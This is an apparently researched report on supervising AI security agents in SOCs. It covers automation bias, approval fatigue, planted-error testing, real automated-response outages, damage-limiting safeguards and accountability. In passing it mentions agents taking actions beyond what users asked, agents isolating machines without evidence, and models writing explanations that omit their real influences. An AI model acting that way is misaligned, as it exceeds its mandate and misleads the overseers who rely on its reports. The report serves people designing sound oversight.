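Microsoft was testing its own product, and the analysts used it for a single session of about 50 minutes. The trial can't show whether they would be more or less careful after six months of mostly correct verdicts.

### A trial with no planted errors

In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to work with or without an investigation agent from Dropzone AI in July and August 2025. Each person investigated two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. Those with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

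They were also more accurate, but the published figures differ on how much. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports 86% and 81% without the agent, which would shrink the advantage from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline claim matches the larger gains.

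Completeness fell on the second alert in both groups, by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. Cloud Security Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but two alerts are not much work, and the login alert may have been harder.

People in the two groups were about equally confident in their findings, which Virtualization Review presents as a sign that the agent did not cause over-reliance. This is weak evidence, because 15% of the people with the agent reached the wrong conclusion on the login alert, and a group's average confidence doesn't show whether those people had doubts. The published results don't describe any deliberate mistakes by the agent, so they can't show whether people would have caught them. Dropzone, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project, although the alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

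### Do explanations help?

If reviewers accept wrong verdicts because they can't see the reasoning, a better explanation should help. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind:

| What the screen showed | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
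|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence score | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| A score, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

For the Saturday alert, an explanation of the third kind might be that the agent would have classified the sign-in as harmless if the employee had used the same provider before. This gives the analyst something to check, which probably explains both the better decisions and the heavier workload. People read the written reasoning fastest, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

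Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, warns that 24 people are too few for broad conclusions. Every condition in the study included an explanation, and the study doesn't give separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. An explanation that makes people agree with a mostly correct AI will raise their accuracy even if it also makes them miss more of its mistakes, as the benign verdicts did in Microsoft's trial.

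A tool can also fail because analysts don't use it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) mentions an explainable AI tool that analysts rarely used in practice and that did not make them more accurate.

Confidence scores have a different problem, because analysts may not know whether to investigate an alert with a score of, say, 30%. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the threshold rule to this decision. In their example, missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, so analysts should investigate any alert that scores above about 9%. Their simulation assumes that analysts who see an unexplained score investigate only above 70%, and as a result miss many more attacks. The simulation shows how much harm this habit would do, but no analysts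 took part, so it doesn't show whether they have it. A screen could avoid the problem by showing the cutoff beside the score.

### Why checking a reliable machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this problem before there were AI agents, mainly in industrial plants where a control system ran the process and an operator was supposed to step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

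Bainbridge also doubted that operators could check a computer's decisions, because companies install the computer to decide faster and consider more information than a person can. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Her argument fits a fast control system better than the Saturday alert, where an analyst can check one sign-in record without repeating the whole investigation. It applies more closely when an analyst has two minutes to read an agent's report based on 25 tool calls.

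Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four stages of work that a company can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the Saturday alert, software could collect the sign-in records and highlight the unfamiliar provider, but leave the analyst to decide whether to disable the account. She would save much of the search time without starting from the agent's answer. But the records the software highlights would still influence her, and if it leaves out the holiday request, she may never think of it.

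How much people rely on a machine also depends on who they are and what is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found weaker effects or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Microsoft's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task and still missed many attacks, so expertise probably reduces the problem without removing it.

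The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a written justification to refuse will therefore encourage acceptance.

### Approval fatigue

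Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. Over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks discussed, above invented facts and data leaks. One manager described how analysts start to trust a model that has worked well, skip a review because it is easier, and "then they skip it again and again." A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

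The interviews don't measure how often this happens. Analysts may also be more careful with some tasks than with others. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mainly used the models to understand technical evidence and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

The evidence from software development is more concrete, because programmers have worked longer with agents that ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval for everything, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving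 it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. A SOC has the same problem if an approval request reads "disable user 4471" and leaves out that this user releases the supplier payments.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, particularly under deadline pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore not show that staff trust the agent, and giving it more autonomy on that basis would be especially risky.

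Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately still allowed about 40% of those seven, although answering 18 requests is not very tiring. They may not have realised that an action exceeded the task, or may not have minded.

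An attacker could also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief who has the finance employee's password could set off fifty harmless alerts, then sign in while the analyst is clearing them.

The same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, so they don't necessarily stop supervising. This may be sensible if they know which actions need attention. For containment, though, an interruption is useful only if it comes before the software has stopped the wrong server.

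### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely investigates alerts herself may gradually lose the ability to judge an investigation. Bainbridge warned of this problem in factories. People forget knowledge they don't use, and the operators who supervised the first automated plants had learned by running plants manually. She worried that the automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to acquire.

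The same could happen in SOCs, where junior analysts learn largely by sorting routine alerts. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, some practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although practitioners also saw models as most helpful to junior staff. If agents take over most routine alerts, a company could save time for several years and then find that it has few people who can supervise the agents.

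There is little direct evidence so far that automation erodes security analysts' skills. Much of the concern comes from aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites *Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots whose subtitle states its finding that cockpit automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Steering an aircraft by hand is a very different skill from deciding whether a login is suspicious. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises research warning that AI assistants weaken users' thinking skills, perhaps without their noticing. If that is right, asking analysts whether they still feel competent won't reveal the problem, and a company would have to test them on cases without AI.

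Automation needn't reduce analysts' practice by much if they move on to alerts that nobody had time for. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated. Analysts could even become more skilled if they spent the saved hours on the difficult cases among these alerts. That depends on management, which may prefer to save the money.

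Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A SOC could do this with little effort by giving every analyst a few alerts a week to handle without the agent's help. Their answers would also provide an independent check on the agent's verdicts.

### Should approval be the default?

Some security commentators think companies rely too much on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) argues against treating approval as the standard safeguard when companies will soon run thousands of agents. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* (2026) opens with an agent that finds and repairs a network fault at 2 a.m., within limits the company had set.

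The case against requiring approval is fairly strong where requests are frequent and mistakes are easy to reverse. Each request delays the response and takes time an analyst could spend on uninvestigated alerts. If she approves most of the agent's mistakes, her review gives the company little protection, and managers may grant the agent more power because they believe a person checks everything. She may also get the blame for a decision she had no realistic way to check.

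But these objections apply mostly to approval as companies usually set it up, where a reviewer has a long queue of verdicts and a button to approve each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers and employers should design the work around what reviewers can actually do. They collect methods from earlier research and add some of their own. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and much of it comes from outside security.

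#### Fewer requests

Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, as in the Security Autonomy Matrix, so that people review only decisions that need their judgement.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. One group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action individually. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them. A company that wants fewer requests therefore has to decide more cases in advance, including some actions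 it will always refuse.

#### Evidence before the verdict

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order with medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice fixed a mistake. On this question, the advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts had judged first. The 7% can't be compared with the rates in Microsoft's trial, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right.

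For the Saturday alert, the screen could show the analyst the sign-in records and the forwarding rule, ask whether she thinks the employee made the sign-in, and show the agent's verdict only after she answers. If she and the agent disagreed, she would look for a record that could settle the question. This takes longer than pressing "confirm", so it suits a small number of serious decisions. It also works only if the company mixes in some alerts that the agent dismissed, because an analyst who knows that she receives only alerts the agent considers malicious already knows its verdict.

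#### Planted test cases

A company can copy Microsoft's method and occasionally insert a wrong verdict to see whether reviewers catch it. This is one of the few ways to find out if an approval step works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a test could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The tests carry the same risk, which the company can reduce by telling reviewers that tests exist, revealing each test immediately afterwards and leaving it out of the agent's accuracy record. The company must also make sure that approving a test doesn't lock out a real employee.

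It takes a long time to estimate one analyst's miss rate reliably. If she sees one planted error a week and misses 46% of them over a year, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 60%. It makes more sense to pool the whole team's results and use them to improve the approval step. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse it to rate employees. Analysts who fear a bad rating might start refusing sound requests in case they are tests.

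#### Time to think

Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A finance manager woken by the phone at 02:35 has had no such preparation, which is another reason for software to take a mild, temporary step first.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation between tasks for people who review all day. They also say reviewers should have no personal stake in approving the machine's output. A stake in refusing, like the finance manager's, can distort the decision too.

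A SOC with thousands of alerts doesn't have time to apply these measures to every decision. A company could reserve them for actions such as stopping the orders database, and test whether its approvers catch planted mistakes there. If the approvers catch very few even with a better design, the company could drop the approval step for actions that are easy to reverse and have them examine blind samples of the agent's work instead.

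## What happens when the response itself does the damage?

Reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes, and many actions run without review, so a company has to expect some wrong responses to go ahead. The harm depends on how far an action spreads before someone notices and how hard it is to reverse. Two such mistakes came from Microsoft's software and one from an employee at Cloudflare, which runs network and storage services for other companies' websites. None involved an LLM agent, but both companies explained the mistakes in enough detail to compare them.

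### Microsoft Defender deletes shortcuts

On Friday 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender, a security product, deleted harmless shortcut files from office computers without asking anyone, and icons vanished from Start menus and taskbars. Microsoft had just updated the patterns Defender uses to recognise threats. The affected computers used a rule that stops code hidden in Office documents from calling Windows functions, and the new pattern for that rule also matched the shortcuts.

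Microsoft's notices, reposted by the reseller AppRiver (2023), put the start of the incident at 08:51 UTC. Users complained publicly, and ITPro's *Windows Defender update deletes Start Menu, Taskbar, Desktop shortcuts* reports that Microsoft then identified the rule and reverted it. A corrected update was ready at 18:03 UTC, a little over nine hours after the incident began. It prevented further deletions but did not restore the missing shortcuts.

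The fault could affect any customer who had turned the rule on in blocking mode and received one of four faulty updates. The notices give no total, but *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) includes a query that counts a customer's devices and checks whether there are more than 10,000, so Microsoft evidently thought some customers might have that many.

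Repairing the damage took much longer than stopping it. Woodgate published a script that recreated the shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected applications. Administrators had to run it on each machine, and users had to sign out and back in. Ten days after the deletions, Microsoft was still improving the script. Administrators quoted in *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* found that the files were not in Defender's quarantine and that the console did not list every deletion, so some companies had neither a copy nor a complete list of what they had lost.

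The programs themselves were still installed, so this was mostly a nuisance. The same fault in a rule that deletes documents would have been far worse. Microsoft promised better testing and deployment, faster detection of such faults, and changes to stop the rule from removing files it was not meant to examine.

### Microsoft reports stolen passwords that nobody stole

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some customers' refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in without a new password check. The logs should have held only information about the tokens. Microsoft invalidated the exposed tokens as a precaution, which should only have made those users sign in again. But the procedure also raised alerts in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, that the users' credentials might have leaked. This explanation comes from a support statement quoted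 in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025).

An administrator who wrote about the incident learned of the problem on Saturday morning, when he could not sign in to Teams. Entra had blocked his account because of the supposed leak. One automated process had produced a false verdict, and another had acted on it. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

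The administrator's organisation had one blocked account. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts at various organisations, including about half a dozen that one user reported. The administrator unblocked himself by resetting his password, which is quick for someone who can read a sign-in log, but other employees may have had to find a help desk on a holiday weekend.

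Microsoft's service health page showed no problem with Entra, so customers had to work out for themselves whether the alerts were real. Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, but the administrator's log shows the event at 05:01 on Saturday. The time falls within Microsoft's range, so Microsoft probably got the day wrong. Many administrators blamed a new component for detecting leaked credentials, which had appeared in this administrator's system less than a minute before the event. Their explanation and Microsoft's could both be true if Microsoft used that component to invalidate the tokens. Microsoft does not appear to have published what it changed afterwards.

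### A Cloudflare employee switches off the storage service

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a routine report about a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service. The employee should have disabled that one site's storage. Instead, they disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every request to R2. Cloudflare (2025) gives this timeline, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
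| 08:12 | The employee disables the gateway |
| 08:14 | Customers' requests start to fail |
| 08:17 | Critical alerts reach the on-call engineers |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the cause |
| 08:46 | They try to switch the gateway back on, but the administration tool itself depends on R2 |
| 08:57 | An operations team with deeper access starts to re-enable the gateway |
| 09:13 | R2 recovers |

Every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes. Uploads to Cloudflare's video and image services, which store their files there, failed too. No customer lost stored files, but Cloudflare dropped up to 13.6% of the log records it was delivering to R2 and up to 4.5% of those it was delivering elsewhere. If a customer whose logs were dropped was under attack that morning, its analysts may have a gap in their evidence.

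The alerts arrived within five minutes, but finding the cause took another 25. The engineers searched the service's deployment history and settings before discovering that someone had issued a valid command. On-call engineers would find such causes faster if they could see a shared list of recent security actions.

Cloudflare blames its tools more than the employee. Its abuse system had checks against accidentally blocking the company's own web addresses, but no similar checks for its own products. Afterwards, Cloudflare made it impossible to disable products in internal accounts and removed the option from the abuse-review screen while it built better safeguards. It also planned to restrict such actions to a smaller group of senior staff and require a second person's approval for unusual ones.

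In March 2025, Cloudflare wrote that having investigators examine each phishing complaint had become unsustainable, and described automating the work. Automation avoids mistakes caused by fatigue, but it can still act on the wrong target, so internal accounts need the same protection from automated actions as from manual ones.

### Has an AI agent caused an outage?

No outage in 2026 appears to have been publicly traced to a security action by an AI agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies let agents act alone, and a company that isolated its own server by mistake has little reason to announce it.

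The closest case is a run of American outages that hit Microsoft 365, air traffic, several large banks, Apple and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network within a week in November 2026. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that badly implemented fixes for flaws found by AI were linked to the NSA and bank outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

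Officials were less specific. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He linked the NSA outage to maintenance of PHP, a common programming language for websites, and said that organisations were patching faster (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The NSA's network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

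Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the company's outage to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and a busy period coincided, so this outage doesn't belong with the others.

So where AI was involved, it seems to have found the weaknesses, and nobody has reported that an agent applied the fixes. The main problem may be the number of fixes. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update repaired about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakage would be about 16% for an organisation that installed all 170 and about 75% for one that installed all 1,400.

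People were presumably approving these changes, but Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance doesn't consider the outages a failure of implementation. He compares them to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse. That is a fair defence of urgent patches, but it doesn't explain why an organisation would patch all its systems in the same week.

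### One mistake repeated, or one large mistake

Microsoft's software made the same mistake wherever the same conditions held. Each deletion or lockout was small and looked like a local fault, so the person affected had little reason to suspect a wider problem. Only Microsoft could have seen the whole pattern, and users were complaining before it withdrew the shortcut rule. Afterwards, its customers had to repair the damage machine by machine or account by account.

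Cloudflare's employee made a single mistake with a powerful tool. It affected every R2 customer and several other Cloudflare products because they all depended on one gateway. The failure was obvious because it was total, and restoring one service fixed it for everyone.

These cases are too few to show whether people or software make more mistakes, and either can do both kinds of damage. An administrator who runs a faulty script on 5,000 laptops repeats a mistake as fast as any security product. Software can also do serious damage with a single error, such as wrongly stopping a payment server. An LLM agent with broad permissions could combine both kinds of damage. The agents in OpenSec isolated machines without evidence against them, much as a hurried person might. If a company runs hundreds of copies of one model, many of them will probably make the same mistake on similar alerts.

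### Engineering that limits the damage

Engineers can limit the harm without knowing in advance which verdicts will be wrong. The table estimates how much six common safeguards would have helped in these cases:

| Safeguard | Deleted shortcuts | Blocked accounts | Cloudflare's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that expire | No, because a deleted file doesn't return | Probably, if the block had lapsed without new evidence | Partly, because the gateway also needed redeploying |
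| One-step undo | Only if Defender had kept the files | Yes, if Microsoft had withdrawn the alerts for everyone | Yes, it could have saved up to half an hour |
| Hourly limit | Yes | Only if Microsoft had applied it across all customers | No, because there was only one action |
| Protected systems | A little, for machines excluded from the rule | A little, for exempt accounts | Yes, it would have prevented the outage |
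| Trial on a few systems | Yes | Probably | No, because the gateway served everyone |
| Copies kept before cleaning | Yes | No | No |

#### Expiry

To make an action expire, the software records an end time when it acts and reverses the action at that time unless someone renews it. This limits the harm from mistakes that nobody notices, as when a laptop stays isolated all weekend because its owner assumes the network is down.

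The timer must not depend on anything the action switched off. If software isolates a laptop, for example, a program on the laptop could run the timer, since a command to reconnect might not get through. The reversal also has to include every step needed to restore service. At Cloudflare, engineers had to re-enable the gateway and also redeploy it to rebuild its routing.

Expiry suits provisional actions, but a short time limit on every takedown would help criminals, because a phishing site that Cloudflare has correctly identified should stay offline. The company could instead let a takedown expire only if a second person hasn't confirmed it within, say, 15 minutes. In February 2025, that limit would have run out at 08:27, 15 minutes before the engineers found the cause.

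#### Undo

Before automated response software changes a system, it should record the system's state so that the change can be undone correctly. Suppose the software wrongly disables 40 accounts, three of which were already disabled because their owners had left the company. An undo command that enabled all 40 would reopen those three, so the command should restore each account to its recorded state instead.

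Analysts should also be able to reverse all of one rule's actions at once. This requires each entry in the action log to record the time, the target, the rule or agent responsible, and the target's previous state. An analyst could then reverse everything a faulty rule had done since nine o'clock without undoing correct lockouts made by other rules. In the Defender case, this would have been impossible even if Defender had kept the files, because the list of deletions was incomplete.

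The people who reverse an automated response also need working tools and accounts. Cloudflare's engineers had identified the problem but couldn't use their usual tool, so they waited for a team with deeper access. Software that can disable accounts could also lock out every administrator who might re-enable them. Companies therefore keep emergency ("break glass") accounts, which automated responses should never act on. Because these accounts also attract attackers, any use of one should page someone. Cloudflare revised its break-glass procedures and made configuration changes safer after two later global outages, in November and December 2025.

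When the company times how long it takes to restore a locked-out volunteer, it should let the night analyst use only the tools she would have in an emergency.

#### Hourly limits

If software may act on a fixed number of systems per hour, then at most

systems affected = hourly limit × hours until someone stops it.

Suppose a company had 5,000 laptops and the faulty Defender rule could act on only 50 an hour. The rule would have damaged up to 460 laptops in the nine hours and 12 minutes before Microsoft's fix, instead of all 5,000. It would have damaged only 50 if it had stopped at the limit and paged a person.

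A limit on automated actions can also help an attacker. If ransomware reaches 300 laptops in ten minutes, software that stops after isolating 50 leaves 250 connected. The on-call analyst should be able to check a few of those 50 and lift the limit with one command. An attacker might also set off harmless alerts to use up the limit before starting the real attack. It is therefore safer to set a separate limit for each kind of action and reserve some extra actions for the threats with the strongest evidence.

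A customer's own limit would not have helped much with the Entra alerts, because an organisation with one blocked account, or even six, would hardly notice anything unusual. Microsoft would have needed to watch for a sudden rise in leaked-credential alerts across all its customers and hold back the lockouts while someone checked.

#### Protected systems

The list of protected accounts and servers should apply to commands from people as well as from software. A rule against disabling internal products, for example, would have stopped Cloudflare's employee.

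A list of protected systems fails when somebody forgets to add one. Cloudflare's protection depended on teams labelling their internal accounts correctly, so the company is changing how it creates accounts to make the protection automatic. Another approach is to refuse any disruptive action on a target whose owner or purpose is unknown. This would delay the response on badly documented systems, but would also give their owners a reason to document them.

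A protected system need not require human approval for every action. The security company e2e-assure would usually let an agent quarantine one workstation and notify someone, but it puts isolating a domain controller, a server that handles logins for a whole network, in a different class. While waiting for approval, the software could still save the domain controller's logs or block a single outside address.

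#### Trial on a few machines

A new rule or patch can go to a few machines first, then to more if nothing breaks. If a fault affects a share *q* of machines, the chance that a trial on *n* randomly chosen machines misses it completely is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a fault affects half of all machines, a trial on ten of them will miss it about once in a thousand times. If it affects one machine in 100, a trial on 50 will miss it about 60% of the time, and the company would need to test about 300 to reduce that to 5%. The Defender fault was probably common enough for a small trial to reveal, if somebody checked the Start menu.

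Microsoft's *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* suggests testing the rules in audit mode, in which Defender records what it would have blocked without blocking it. The January deletions affected only customers using blocking mode. But a customer could have tested the rule in December and still lost its shortcuts, because Microsoft's update changed what the rule matched. Testing therefore has to cover updates as well as the original rule.

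While a company tests an update, most of its machines lack protection against the newest attacks. Steinhauer says teams don't always have time to test every patch fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws. For an urgent update, a company might shorten the trial to an hour but include a payment server and a branch-office laptop among the test machines, not just 50 identical computers in the IT department.

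#### Evidence before cleaning

Cleaning a system can erase the records that would show whether the response was right. In the Saturday case, deleting the thief's forwarding rule would erase the record of where the invoices went. The software should switch the rule off and save its contents and creation time before anyone deletes it.

The same applies to an infected laptop. Its memory may hold the attacker's running program and even the key to encrypted files, and turning the laptop off normally erases that memory. Isolating the laptop but leaving it on gives responders time to copy the memory and then the disk before they reinstall the system. If files are being encrypted and isolation won't stop it, saving the remaining files may matter more than saving the evidence, and responders should turn the laptop off at once.

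Copies take up storage and may contain private messages or stolen passwords, so the company has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them. That date should be well after employees usually report problems. If the software deletes its copies after a day, an employee locked out on Friday may find on Monday that nobody can establish why.

### Actions that no command can reverse

Undoing a response may restore only part of what was lost. When Cloudflare's gateway came back, customers could read their files again, but the dropped logs were gone. Similarly, a restarted server may lose work that was only in its memory.

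The intruder also learns from containment that someone has found him. If the analyst disables the finance employee's account and then re-enables it because she isn't sure it was stolen, a real thief knows to switch to another account or destroy his traces. Taking a correct action and then reversing it can therefore do more harm than taking no action.

A company can often postpone a permanent step, for example by quarantining an email instead of deleting it. If an access key leaks, the company can disable it immediately and wait a week before deleting it. If that breaks a forgotten program that prints shipping labels, an engineer can briefly re-enable the key while replacing it. Re-enabling it gives anyone who stole the key another chance to use it, so the engineer should first restrict it to the label printer's address.

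## Who answers for a wrong automated action?

Even with good safeguards, some wrong responses will do harm that nobody can reverse, and somebody has to answer for it. Suppose the payments due at eight on the Saturday in the example are the wages of 900 employees. All six members of the finance team are at a conference abroad, and none of their accounts has used the hotel's network before. At 02:11 the company's agent concludes that thieves have stolen all six accounts. The accounts are on the protected list, so the agent asks the finance manager and his deputy for approval, but both are asleep. After 30 minutes without an answer, the timeout rule lets the software disable the accounts, so the wages don't go out until Monday.

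Someone who asks who is responsible for a wrong automated action may be asking who has to repair the damage (operational responsibility), who gave the software its authority (managerial), who pays under agreements the company signed beforehand (contractual), or whom a court or regulator can hold liable (legal).

Suppose the agent made the opposite mistake. A thief has signed in to one of the accounts. The agent finds the conference in the employee's calendar, attributes the sign-in to travel and closes the alert, which lets the thief read her mail for four months.

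| | Finance team locked out on payday | Real attack closed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | The analyst on shift restores the accounts, and finance sends the wages | An incident commander starts an investigation, four months late |
| Managerial | Whoever accepted the 30-minute timeout | Whoever let the agent close travel alerts without review |
| Contractual | Mostly the company, because the supplier's contract probably limits what the supplier owes | The company, perhaps with help from cyber insurance or a supplier's breach warranty |
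| Legal | The company, to employees who received their wages late | The company, to regulators and to people whose data the thief took |

Whoever accepted the rule that silence counts as approval answers, as a manager, for the payday lockout, even though both managers were asleep at the time. If the finance manager agreed to the rule because he wanted fewer calls at night, he shares the blame.

The closed alert is harder to trace because four months have passed and because closing an alert of this kind needed no approval, so there is no approver to question. The only people who can answer for the closure are those who decided what the agent could close and how many of its closures someone would check.

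### Owners and records inside the organisation

In *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, Addington (2026) argues that a company must decide who is responsible internally before its first incident, because responsibility "cannot terminate at the vendor's logo." He expects the security chief, the platform owner and a model-risk team to share that responsibility. Banks already have such teams to check the models they use for lending and trading.

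It makes sense for the three to share the work, since each knows something the others don't. Sharing accountability works less well, because after a wrong action each can plausibly point to the other two. The company can consult all three and still name one accountable person for each workflow, as the Security Autonomy Matrix requires. That person must be able to withdraw the agent's authority without another department's permission, or they can't reasonably answer for what it does.

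Addington also wants systems to store their reasoning and the inputs behind each decision, and to let staff replay a case afterwards. He doubts that "the model recommended it" will satisfy regulators, auditors, insurers or lawyers. For the lockout, the company would need roughly these records:

| What people will ask on Monday | What the company should have kept |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have at 02:11? | Every query and its result, saved as they were at the time |
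| Which agent was it? | The model version, instructions and permissions in force that night |
| Whom did it ask? | The requests to both managers, with times, and a note that neither replied |
| What would they have seen? | A copy of the request as it appeared on their phones |
| Why did the software go ahead? | The timeout rule, with the name of the person who accepted it and the date |
| What did it change? | All six commands, their results and each account's previous state |

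The wording of the request is easy to overlook. Even if the manager had been awake, he might have approved a request that read "Disable 6 users?". If the request had named the six people and the hotel, he would have known immediately that the agent was wrong, because he was staying at that hotel.

The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the night analyst's account, the directory will record that she disabled six colleagues' accounts at 02:41. The records should be kept in storage that the agent can't alter, since an attacker who takes control of the agent could otherwise use it to erase them.

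A replay can't replace the stored record, because a language model may investigate the same alert differently each time. Replays can still help explain the mistake. If the agent makes the same mistake about the six accounts in 45 of 50 replays, it has a fault that will recur at the next conference. If it does so only once, the company had bad luck, and ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Staff should read the agent's stored reasoning with some caution, because a model can write a sensible explanation that omits what actually influenced it.

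Companies need to keep records of closed alerts the longest. Mandiant found that half of espionage intrusions went undetected for more than 122 days, so a company that deletes the agent's records after 90 days will often be unable to explain why the agent dismissed the first alert. Keeping the records for a year would cover most such cases.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media reported them. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb moral and legal blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A summary by EPIC, an association of ethnographers who work in industry, adds that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

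Examples in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control panel light showed that the system had ordered a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut and acted accordingly. In 2018, the Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

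The night analyst could end up in the same position. Suppose the agent sends its requests to her instead of to finance. She has forty to review that hour, the six lockouts look well supported, and she approves them. The incident report then records that an analyst approved a mistaken lockout, and the company sends her for retraining. This is unfair to her and doesn't fix the cause, because the agent will still misread hotel networks and the next analyst will still have forty requests an hour.

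#### Does approval make responsibility clearer?

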